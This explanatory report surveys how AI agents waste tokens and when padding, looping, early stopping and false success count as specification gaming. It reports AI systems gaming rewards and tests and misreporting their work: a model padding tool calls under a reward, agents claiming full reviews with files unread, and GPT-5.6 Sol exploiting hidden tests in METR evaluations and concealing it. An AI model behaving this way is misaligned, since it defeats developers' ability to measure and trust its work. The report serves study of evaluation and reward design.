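Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, define waste by a removal test. Text that an agent generates is waste if deleting it would leave all the useful work in place. After reading a sample of runs, they settled on four patterns:

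- Restate: the agent repeats information that is already in its context, such as a policy from its instructions or the plan it gave one step earlier.
- Duplicate-Fetch: the agent calls a tool for information that it already has and that hasn't changed, such as the contents of a file nobody has edited.
- Padding: the agent writes text that does nothing for the task, such as a sign-off or a long expression of sympathy to a customer.
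- Detour: the agent tries something reasonable that turns out to be unnecessary, such as an approach it later abandons or a lookup whose result it never uses.

Zeng and colleagues treat detours separately because an agent searching for a bug can't know in advance which file contains it. The other patterns are "strict waste", which the agent could have avoided using what it already knew. *LAMB* (2026) also classifies redundant actions. It doesn't use hindsight, so exploring an unchecked location doesn't count as redundant just because a shorter route existed.

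The choice of what to count as wasted work can change the total a lot. In the invented twelve-step repair, the agent reruns a failing test at steps 6 to 8 without changing anything, and these reruns make up 25% of the output tokens. Also counting the wrong edit and its first test as a detour raises the share to 42%, though the agent may have needed that failure to find the right edit.

To find waste in many runs, the researchers gave a language model each complete run, including user messages and tool results, but did not tell it whether the run had succeeded. The model quoted every passage in the agent's output that could be deleted without changing the outcome, labelled each one, and listed the later steps that relied on what remained. A program then found the quotations in the record, deleted them and recounted the tokens.

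The judge's instructions cover borderline cases. Rerunning a test after an edit does not count as a duplicate. Copying out the rule that basic economy tickets can't be refunded counts as restating, but applying the rule to a particular booking does not. If a customer asks the agent to double-check something, the repeated lookup counts as a detour.

### What happened when the waste was cut

A language model acting as a judge can misjudge a run, such as by taking length as a sign of success, so Zeng and colleagues tested the judge's marks by deleting the text it had marked. They used Kimi-K3, an open model whose full reasoning is visible. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, and MCP-Atlas, a set of open-ended tasks with many unfamiliar tools.

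In one experiment, researchers deleted all the text a judge had marked as strict waste before a chosen point, then let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through didn't change the share of tasks solved. On MCP-Atlas, deleting it after the second or third step also made little difference, but deleting it after the first step reduced success from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went from unsolved to solved. The judge had marked almost half of what the agent had written by then, and some of it apparently mattered. Restating the request may help a model start in the right direction, though the experiment didn't test that separately.

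In another experiment, the researchers sampled the agent's next action 16 times with the full history and 16 times with the marked reasoning deleted. Deleting the marked reasoning produced a statistically significant shift in the next action at 3.0% of the points tested on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. Deleting all the earlier reasoning did so at 25.0% and 37.9%, respectively. At the threshold they used, about 5% of points would show a shift by chance, so for the marked reasoning, only the 10.5% on MCP-Atlas suggests that it often affected what the agent did.

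Finally, they removed restated text and padding from the reasoning while the agent was still working. The model then wrote a new reply and tool call based on the shortened reasoning.

| Reasoning deleted | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Solved, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restated text and padding (41% and 46% of reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

On the software tasks, about two-fifths of the reasoning was dispensable. The evidence from MCP-Atlas is weaker, because removing the marked 46% lowered performance by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9 points for removing everything. The judge removed text only after the model had generated it, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning in this way saves money. The agents in both the resumed and the pruned runs also kept their detours, which made up most of the waste for almost every model.

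### How much of the output was waste

Zeng and colleagues then applied the judge to six models on four benchmarks, and it marked roughly 18% of output tokens as waste. For more than 45% of tasks, one agent's waste was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the same task. The 18% doesn't include the tokens processed when agents reread the wasted text at later steps.

The share of waste varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents first have to find out which tools they need. All six models generally had a higher share of waste in their visible replies and tool calls when they failed, but Kimi-K3's reasoning had more waste in successful runs. Models with a lower share of waste did not tend to have lower success rates.

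The share of waste rose with context length on some benchmarks, fell on others, and hardly changed on the rest. In Kimi-K3's reasoning, the share was usually highest early in the run and lower towards the end, so a cap that cuts off the end of a run would miss much of the waste.

Some of the waste came from the runtime. OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw started the software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and retries in many runs. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own program rejected, so the model had to make the call again. Such failures raise the step count even though the model has chosen a sensible action.

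Another way to measure excess is to compare a run with the cheapest one that would reliably succeed. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) uses tasks for which the researchers can construct that run. If it costs *C*(min) and the agent spends *C*(actual), the excess is

(*C*(actual) − *C*(min)) / *C*(min).

A value of 4 means that the agent used five times what was necessary. The paper calculates the excess only for successful runs, since a failed run isn't efficient however little it uses. It finds the largest excess on the simplest tasks, so difficulty can't account for all the extra activity.

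Individual runs show where the excess comes from. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a web agent had to put two products in a shopping cart and remove one. Nine actions would have been enough, but the agent took 13, partly because it joined both product names in one search and got no results. In *RideWay* (2026), a user arranging an airport pickup told the agent twice to handle it, and the agent still asked for the same address three times. Both runs succeeded, so a pass-or-fail score would not show the extra activity.

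### Activity that the removal test misses

Work that a judge would not delete as waste can still achieve nothing. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access on SWE-bench Verified, agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. The agents produced substantially more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered many of the retries reasonable.

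Something similar happened when the researchers raised Kimi-K3's reasoning setting. Moving from "low" to "high" used another 0.99 million tokens and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. Moving from "high" to "max" used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable improvement. On tasks the model solved at both of these settings, "max" cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. Some of the additional reasoning may have been useful because it made the answers more certain, even though the success rate stayed the same. The removal test can't show how much of it did that.

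The 18% is therefore an estimate of removable text. As an estimate of useless activity, it could be too high because it includes exploration that made sense at the time, or too low because it leaves out reasonable attempts at something that had become impossible.

### Do longer runs fail more often?

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of bugs and found that failed runs took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps on average. The paper suggests that stopping early could reduce the computation wasted on runs that will fail. But hard tasks cause both long runs and failures, so this correlation doesn't show that extra steps do any harm.

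*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two bugs in the Django web framework, one of which an agent fixed in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. If every run on the easier bug took 20 steps and every run on the harder one took 60 (invented figures), the ten failed runs would average 56 steps and the ten successful ones 24. Yet length would not help predict which runs on either bug would fail.

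The rule for ending a run also affects its length. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of four sets of tasks. They were shorter on the fourth, where a round ended whenever the model produced anything other than a tool call. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that when short runs succeed more often, the cause could be an efficient search, a rule that ends runs early, or a low step cap.

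*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bugs. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Comparing different agents on the same bug gave the opposite result. On the 416 bugs that only some agents fixed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. Agents fail more often on hard bugs, and a given bug is more likely to be fixed by capable agents, which may also be the ones that check their work. Two agents that attempted a one-line fix in Django took 37 and 36 actions. The first made a single edit, ran several checks and succeeded. The second edited the code many times, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

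Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared runs of the same agent on the same task. They ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 bugs and ranked each set of four runs by cost. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off, while repeated views and edits of the same file increased sharply in the more expensive runs.

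This is better evidence that high token use isn't a sign of success, because differences in ability and difficulty can't explain it. It still doesn't show what would have happened if the runs that used more tokens had stopped sooner, since a run that meets an obstacle may need twice the tokens to reach the same result. Finding that out requires changing the allowance, as Li and colleagues did in the construction tasks.

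The same confounding can make a failure predictor look much better than it is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how often predictors gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor based only on how often each agent failed each task scored up to 0.945 across all runs, but exactly 0.5 among runs by the same agent on the same task. Predictors that used data from the run itself scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on that second comparison early in a run, and did better later. In replays with fixed token budgets, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when predictors scored about 0.84 to 0.93. A predictor with a good overall score can therefore help a developer decide which tasks should get more tokens, but that score is a poor reason to end a particular run.

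### How each measure can rise without progress

Agents can spend many steps on something they can't do. Human annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, divided each task into subgoals and checked every step against them. They judged that 59.8% of steps advanced a subgoal. Completed subgoals took 6.2 steps on average, while agents spent 18.8 on infeasible ones. Only 2.0% of subgoals were infeasible, but a rising step count would have been an especially misleading sign of progress on them.

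Counting only distinct calls excludes exact repeats, which were already uncommon in DetourBench, but it doesn't ensure that each call returns something new. In a software repair described in *TraceLite* (2026), an agent used different tool operations at two steps and got the same list of code changes both times. Across the runs in that study, 41.75% of tool results overlapped with another result in the same run. Overlap can be useful, for example when an agent rereads a file to see the effect of an edit.

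Elapsed time depends heavily on the agent. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, unsuccessful runs averaged 48.5 minutes for a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes for Claude Haiku. A failed run can still make partial progress, so these averages don't show how much of that time was useless.

| Measure | What people take it to show | How it can rise without progress | Evidence |
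|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | How far the agent has got | The agent keeps attempting something that can't be done | Observed in *OSWorld-Pro* |
| Distinct calls | How much new information it has gathered | Different calls return the same information | Observed in *TraceLite* |
| Tokens | How much work or reasoning it has done | The agent restates its instructions or plan | Observed by Zeng and colleagues |
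| Elapsed time | How much effort the task has taken | The agent waits for a program that has frozen | Logically possible |

### Companies that counted tokens

In 2026, people at some large companies began ranking employees by the number of tokens they used. A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard that awarded titles such as "Token Legend", and Munis (2026) reported that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees ran agents for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard went offline after the news site The Information reported on it. Microsoft had run an internal leaderboard since January, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told staff token use would not count in performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching it anyway. Unlike the agents in the studies above, these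 employees had a visible reason to raise the count.

Other companies set limits. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and had capped employees' token spending in June. The same article cites a Financial Times report that employees elsewhere had used AI for useless tasks to climb the rankings. SemiAnalysis describes budgets as the new norm, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. It considers the reports about Meta and Uber overstated, however, and says it did not find the same poor incentives at other organisations. The reports document some deliberate waste, but they don't establish what share of the tokens was useless.

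## When is satisfying such a measure specification gaming?

The Meta employees who left agents running for hours were gaming the token count, because they wanted a higher place on a leaderboard. An agent that restates its instructions also raises the count, but nobody has shown that it does so because of the count. It may only be wasteful, and a log of tokens can't be used to tell gaming from waste.

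### The literal objective and the intended one

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over instead.

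In another, an agent controlled a boat in a racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Rewarding intermediate steps, known as reward shaping, can change which behaviour scores best, as it did here. One form of shaping avoids the problem by giving points when the agent reaches a better position and taking them back when it leaves, so a full circle earns nothing. A fixed bonus for every tool call lacks this protection because the agent keeps the bonus whatever the call achieves.

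Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also note that there is no objective way to distinguish an unwanted loophole from a welcome new solution. The distinction depends on what the designer wanted, which the reward may not capture.

Researchers don't agree on how specification gaming differs from reward hacking. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) treats the terms as synonyms, and calls their form in research agents "tool-call hacking". *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also treats them as synonyms at first, but later lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Here, reward hacking means specification gaming in which the measure is a reward used in training. Specification gaming can also occur without a reward, as when an agent games a benchmark's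 tests or a rule in its prompt.

### Which measures can be hacked?

A formal criterion comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′) and *J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′).

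If no such pair exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. If its owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it leaves more rooms dirty.

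Gate-Neg, a budget reward from Lamb and colleagues that gives −1 for any overspend, fails this criterion. Suppose one agent completes half its tasks within budget and overspends on the rest, while a second completes a tenth and gives up on the others before reaching the limit. The first averages 0 and the second 0.1, so the second scores higher despite completing only a fifth as many tasks. Gate, which gives 0 for an overspend, averages 0.5 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second. These averages equal the agents' success rates within budget, so if that is the goal, the worse agent can't score higher.

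Almost any proxy fails the criterion if the agent could adopt any policy, including partly random ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. A step count is hackable, but so are much better measures. The criterion also doesn't show whether training will find the bad policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. Lamb and colleagues found that training with penalties for overspending substantially raised success within budget compared with the untrained models. If the untrained model is the base policy, an agent trained with Gate-Neg would probably not be reward hacking by this definition, even though its reward is hackable.

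A measure can also mislead people when no agent games it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) list four mechanisms behind this, two of which help distinguish gaming from other cases. In the causal kind, someone raises a measure that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. For example, a developer who notices that successful runs end with a test might require ten tests in every run. An agent that runs the extra tests is only following instructions, so the mistake is the developer's. In the adversarial kind, someone with a different goal acts on the measure, as the employees did with the leaderboard.

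### A one-step stopping rule

A simple model shows how a reward can push an agent to continue too long or stop too soon. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that the task is complete if the agent stops after *n* steps, and let a completed task be worth 1. Each step uses *k* thousand tokens and contains one tool call. The agent pays a penalty of λ per thousand tokens and may earn a bonus of *b* per call. Its expected return from stopping after *n* steps is

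*p*(*n*) + *nb* − *nk*λ.

Taking exactly one more step raises this if

*p*(*n* + 1) − *p*(*n*) + *b* > *k*λ.

An agent that follows this rule continues while the gain in success probability, plus the bonus, exceeds the token penalty. The table uses steps of 2,000 tokens, so *k* = 2.

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Bonus per call | Gain needed to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | More than 0.02 | Stops once a step adds less than 0.02 |
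| 0.01 | 0.03 | More than −0.01 | Continues to the cap even if steps add nothing |
| 0.05 | None | More than 0.10 | Abandons a task on which each step adds 0.05 |

With the bonus, each useless step earns a net 0.01. A hundred such steps earn as much as completing the task, although a lower cap would limit the total.

The higher penalty has the opposite effect. If each step adds 0.05 to the probability of success, twenty steps make success certain but incur 2.00 in penalties, for a return of −1, while stopping at once returns 0. At the lower penalty, the same twenty steps return 0.60. Whether the agent that stops is gaming the reward depends on how the penalty was chosen. If the penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens reflects their actual cost relative to the value of the task, stopping is correct. If the developer chose it to discourage rambling and still wanted the task done, the agent is gaming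 the reward by stopping without achieving the intended outcome.

The rule looks only one step ahead, so it fails when the returns come later. In the invented twelve-step repair, reading the first file doesn't make the test pass, and neither do the next two. With a penalty of 0.01 and no bonus, the rule ends that run before it starts, although completing all twelve steps would leave 1 − 12 × 0.02 = 0.76. A better rule considers every later stopping point and continues if, for some number of further steps *m*,

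*p*(*n* + *m*) − *p*(*n*) + *m*(*b* − *k*λ) > 0.

This would save the repair but not the task in the last row of the table, where no step is worth taking however far ahead the agent looks.

An agent also has to estimate *p*(*n*), and a wrong estimate can end a run early even when the reward is well chosen. If the agent is 99% sure that the task is complete, it expects another step to add at most 0.01. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, it therefore stops without checking. If its confidence was misplaced, the result is a false success caused by a mistake about the task.

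Language models are not known to carry out this calculation. But training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, so the rule indicates which behaviour a reward encourages, and the numbers determine how strongly. Lamb and colleagues tested a reward called Linear-Cost, which penalises spending from the first action, much as λ does here. On average, models trained with it came within 3.75 percentage points of the best success rate within budget, closer than those trained with Gate-Neg. A penalty on every token therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent abandon its work.

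### Agents trained on their tool calls

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *One Policy Is Enough* that a reward caused padding. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer chemistry questions with tools that look up compounds or calculate their properties. Each question came with a reference solution of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. In one version, the reward was the share of reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. This reward did not penalize additional calls or depend on the final answer.

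After 100 training steps, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already called. It selected 98.25% of the reference tools, but in 97% of runs it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. The average of 18.33 is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated limit of 16 calls, and the reported precision and recall imply about 15.7. By either figure, the model made far too many calls. The untrained model's precision and recall imply only about 3.2 calls, so the overuse wasn't present before training.

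Dariani and colleagues then trained the same model with rewards that also took precision into account, so that unnecessary calls lowered the score.

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls that reused a tool | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference calls made | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| Tool names, with precision | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Tool names and arguments, with precision | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
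| Tool names with precision, plus reported values | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The third reward still did not depend on the answer, yet the model always gave one. This reward penalized unnecessary calls, so the model scored higher if it stopped making them, and it stopped by answering. The share of correct answers also rose, from 54% before training to 60%. These results cover one small model and one set of questions, but the reward probably caused the difference, because the starting model and the tasks stayed the same while the reward changed.

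The opposite failure appeared in *S1-VL* (2026), which trained a model to answer scientific questions about images. The model could run code to crop or enlarge an image. The first reward weighted a correct answer at 0.5, consistency at 0.3 and efficient tool use at 0.2. The model got the full efficiency score for making no calls or one call, and a lower score for making more. During training, it stopped using the tool altogether.

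The efficiency score doesn't fully explain this, because a single call would have earned just as much. The paper gives the consistency score as a second cause. If the model cropped an image, that score also depended on whether the crop contained the right evidence, so a high score was easier to get without cropping, and tool use earned no extra reward to offset that risk. The paper doesn't report how accuracy changed when the calls stopped, so it isn't clear how many of the missing calls the model needed.

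The researchers changed the efficiency score to 0 for no calls and added a bonus for making at least one. The model started using the tool again. But the first call now adds 0.2 to the reward, apart from any effect on accuracy or consistency, so the model has an incentive to crop the image even when it can answer from the original.

A reward can also depend on both the activity and the result of the task. *OpenReward* (2025) trains models that judge long answers and can search for evidence. The model gets credit for using tools only when its final judgement is correct. Without that condition, it searched too much. When the researchers rewarded only the final judgement, it did what they call "lazy searching". Credit for using tools seems to have been useful here, provided that the model couldn't earn it with a wrong judgement.

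Some other training studies describe the incentive to pad and a remedy, but don't measure how much padding results. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for covering the reference calls encourages it to make more calls, since each one is another chance of a match. To counter this, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of calls above an allowance. It counts calls rather than steps, so three necessary calls in a single step don't look excessive. It also includes questions that need no tool, on which the model gets full reward if it makes no calls and no reward otherwise.

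*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the final answer, so unnecessary calls are not penalised as long as the answer is right. In the stopping rule, both *b* and λ are then 0. A useless call doesn't change the reward, so the model has no incentive to make it or avoid it. Habits that arise under such a reward are waste that training failed to remove, rather than specification gaming. The paper proposes using a second language model to judge whether a competent model could have answered without the tool, and penalising only the calls judged unnecessary.

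Repeated calls can also mislead a judge during training. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards coding agents for completing stages of their work as well as for solving the task, and a language model checks some of the stages. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix a fault, an agent might run the same test several times and get credit for attempts it never made. The paper presents this as a risk and adds a penalty for steps that repeat a command or do nothing.

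The penalty's effect depends on how other attempts at the same task turn out. Training compares several attempts, and the stage rewards apply only if none succeed or at least three-quarters do. In a successful run, a step in a completed stage scores 1.5, and the penalty cuts this to −1. If every attempt fails, a step scores −1.2 in a stage that fails the check and −0.8 in one that passes, which the penalty lowers to −1. A repeated test that the judge wrongly accepts therefore still scores higher than an honest step in an unfinished stage, though the penalty halves its advantage. By these formulas, the protection is weakest on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

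Evidence on early stopping is less direct. Gate-Neg gives agents an incentive to give up, which may explain why agents trained with it succeeded less often, but this is a conjecture. None of the experiments rewarded an agent just for announcing that it had finished, so they don't show whether such a reward would produce false claims of completion.

### How METR scored cheating

The stopping rule assumes that *p*(*n*) refers to real success. In practice, a developer estimates success with a test, and an agent can game that too. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

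METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard runtime. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

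| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows describe the same runs of the same model. Treating cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks in the permitted way. This may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Treating cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any method. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

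OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The result concerns the measure of success, not counts of steps, calls or tokens. The longest estimate, 270 hours, doesn't mean that the agent worked for that long. A developer who replaces a step limit with hidden tests has a signal much closer to the task, but an agent that can read or infer the tests may satisfy them without doing the work.

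### Telling gaming from error

Looping, premature stopping, padding and false success describe what happened in a run. To decide whether any of them is specification gaming, one can ask:

1. Was the measure an objective? The agent must have had a reason to satisfy it, such as a reward in training, an instruction, or a score it was trying to raise. A counter that only the runtime reads doesn't qualify.
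2. Did the behaviour respond to the measure? The best evidence is a comparison in which the measure changes and the task stays the same.
3. Did the agent have evidence that the task was unfinished?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes and the agent hasn't achieved the intended outcome, the behaviour fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming. The third question isn't part of that definition, but it affects the remedy. An agent that lacked the evidence may need a better way to check its work, while one that had the evidence and carried on needs a different incentive.

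| Behaviour | Was the measure an objective? | Did behaviour respond to it? | Evidence that work remained? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: the chemistry model calls tools until its limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, it had given no answer | Gaming |
| Looping: Qwen3-8B repeats a call missing from its summarised history | None known | No, it responded to the missing record | Incomplete | Error |
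| Premature stopping: a Gate-Neg agent gives up within budget | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Possibly gaming |
| Premature stopping: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answers 49 items out of millions | None known | Untested | Yes, a warning that the output was incomplete | Probably error |
| Padding: coding agents restate their instructions | None known | Untested | Varies | Waste |
| False success: agents claim a full review with files unread | Unknown | Untested | Yes, in their own records | Undecided |

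Each of the four labels can therefore apply to both gaming and error. A detector that compares only tool names would also have flagged many of the chemistry model's repeated tool uses as looping, but they count as gaming because they largely disappeared when the reward changed. Qwen3-8B's repeats depended on whether its history included the last call, which suggests that missing information caused them rather than an incentive.

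Sonnet 4.5's "context anxiety" in Devin is a mixed case. The agent was clearly responding to its estimate of the remaining context, because it worked normally once Cognition raised the apparent limit. But nothing in Cognition's account suggests that the model was rewarded for finishing with context left over, so the simplest explanation is that it misjudged how much remained.

False success is hardest to classify because the first question usually has no public answer. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the rewards they use in training. A developer might have rewarded reports that sounded complete, or used a judge that scored them higher, and an outsider couldn't tell from the final model alone. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making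 them less honest. Gaming is therefore a plausible explanation for the false claims of a full review, but this work doesn't establish that it occurred in those runs.

Researchers could test whether a given model's reward causes its false claims by training two copies on the same tasks, rewarding one based on the agent's claim and the other based on the checked result. If false claims rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the likely cause. Dariani and colleagues ran an equivalent experiment for tool calls.

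Whether a behavior counts as gaming can also change after training. A model that learned to pad its work because each call earned a bonus may keep padding in a product that has no such bonus. The padding then satisfies no current measure, and removing a counter from the runtime won't stop it. It is a result of earlier gaming and should be corrected in training.

### Does gaming require intent?

In ordinary speech, gaming a measure means exploiting it on purpose. A student who copies an answer is gaming because they know the teacher wanted something else, but a student who misreads the question is not. On this view, calling an agent's behaviour gaming without evidence of purpose risks treating an accident as deliberate. A practical argument for the distinction is that an agent that deliberately exploits a loophole may look for another when its developer closes the first, whereas one that picked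 up a bad habit may not.

The main technical definitions don't require the agent to intend to game the measure. They depend on the designer's intention, which determines the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues count the boat and the Lego arm as specification gaming, though neither system needed a representation of its designers' goals. Requiring intent would exclude these standard examples. METR likewise defines cheating by what the model does, and Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent.

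Part of the disagreement is about words, and writers can avoid it by stating which question they are asking. A developer deciding whether a stop signal is safe to use needs to know whether agents can satisfy it without doing the work, whatever their reasons. Those reasons matter a great deal for predicting what an agent will do when the signal changes.

There is some evidence about an agent's reasons for exploiting a measure, but it is weaker than evidence about its behaviour. A simple mistake is less likely if the agent writes in its reasoning that it is exploiting the scorer, or if it hides what it did. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which an agent that had only misunderstood the rules would have had no reason to do. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could pressure it to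 conceal its intentions. A model trained that way might exploit a measure just as often but leave less evidence of why.

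## What can decide that the work is done?

Counters can end a run, but only evidence about the result can show that the task is complete. Developers can get that evidence in several ways, from asking the agent to output a fixed phrase to recomputing its answer. These methods differ mostly in how much they rely on the agent's own report.

### The Ralph loop

Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes the purest form of the Ralph loop as a single line of shell script that passes a prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and then passes it the same file again. The line contains no stopping test, so the loop runs until someone interrupts it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* traces the current interest in such loops to Huntley's July 2025 article.

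Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, keeps the agent working until it prints a phrase set by the user, such as "DONE", or reaches the user's maximum number of iterations. If the agent tries to end the session before then, the plugin blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again. The files and their version history stay as the agent left them, so it can build on its earlier work.

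This gives an agent that stopped too early another chance, but the phrase is still a self-report, because the plugin only looks for the text and doesn't test the work. *Ralph Loop Command*, the plugin's instructions, tells the agent to print the phrase only if it is completely true, and never just to escape the loop. This instruction may make the phrase more reliable, but the plugin can't enforce it. The user's prompt can make passing tests a condition for printing the phrase, which ties it to a better measure, but the plugin still relies on the agent's report that the tests passed.

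The design also forces an agent that can't do the task to either use up its iterations or falsely claim that it finished. According to a copy of the documentation, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, the plugin looks for one exact phrase, so a user can't set "SUCCESS" for completion and "BLOCKED" for getting stuck. The same document recommends relying on the iteration limit as the main safeguard.

### Goals in Codex

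OpenAI added a more elaborate loop to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. The user sets an objective, and Codex keeps working until it judges the objective complete or uses up its token budget.

According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a goal belongs to one conversation and can be active, paused, complete or budget-limited. 60ke's Chinese-language analysis of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, also lists blocked and usage-limited states. By that account, the model can mark a goal only as complete or blocked, and the user or the system controls the other states, including paused and budget-limited.

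When a turn ends, Codex starts another only if the goal is active and within budget, the conversation is idle, and no user message or other work is waiting. A turn that only produces a plan doesn't trigger another one. If an automatic turn contains no tool call, Codex suppresses the next one to avoid an unproductive loop. Rereading a file counts as a tool call, so a turn that does only that can still be followed by another.

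Before marking a goal complete, Codex has to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. In OpenAI's example, a web service should answer 95% of checkout requests within 120 milliseconds without failing its correctness tests. If the 95th-percentile response time falls from 180 to 135 milliseconds, the goal isn't complete. It also isn't complete if the time reaches 110 milliseconds but the tests fail. If the benchmark won't run, Codex should report the obstacle.

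When its budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. A spent budget doesn't count as completion, so the user gets an account of unfinished work instead of something that looks like a final answer.

The audit still depends on the agent's judgement. In another guide, OpenAI explains that Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. Anthropic's `/goal` uses a separate model as the evaluator, but that model can only read the conversation. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a similar check for the agent Hermes, in which a separate model judges completion from the agent's last response. This is less helpful because a false claim of success would appear in that response.

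These guides describe what the developers intended, but OpenAI's guide to goals gives no success rates, with or without the audit.

### Rechecking and independent review

The closest evidence on such audits comes from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026), which compared 17 ways of checking coding agents' work. It used seven models on 31 computer-terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In some designs, when the agent tried to finish, the runtime either asked it to recheck its work or rejected the attempt and told it to keep working. In others, a separate critic model examined the work in a fresh context, ran its own checks, and sent its findings to the agent.

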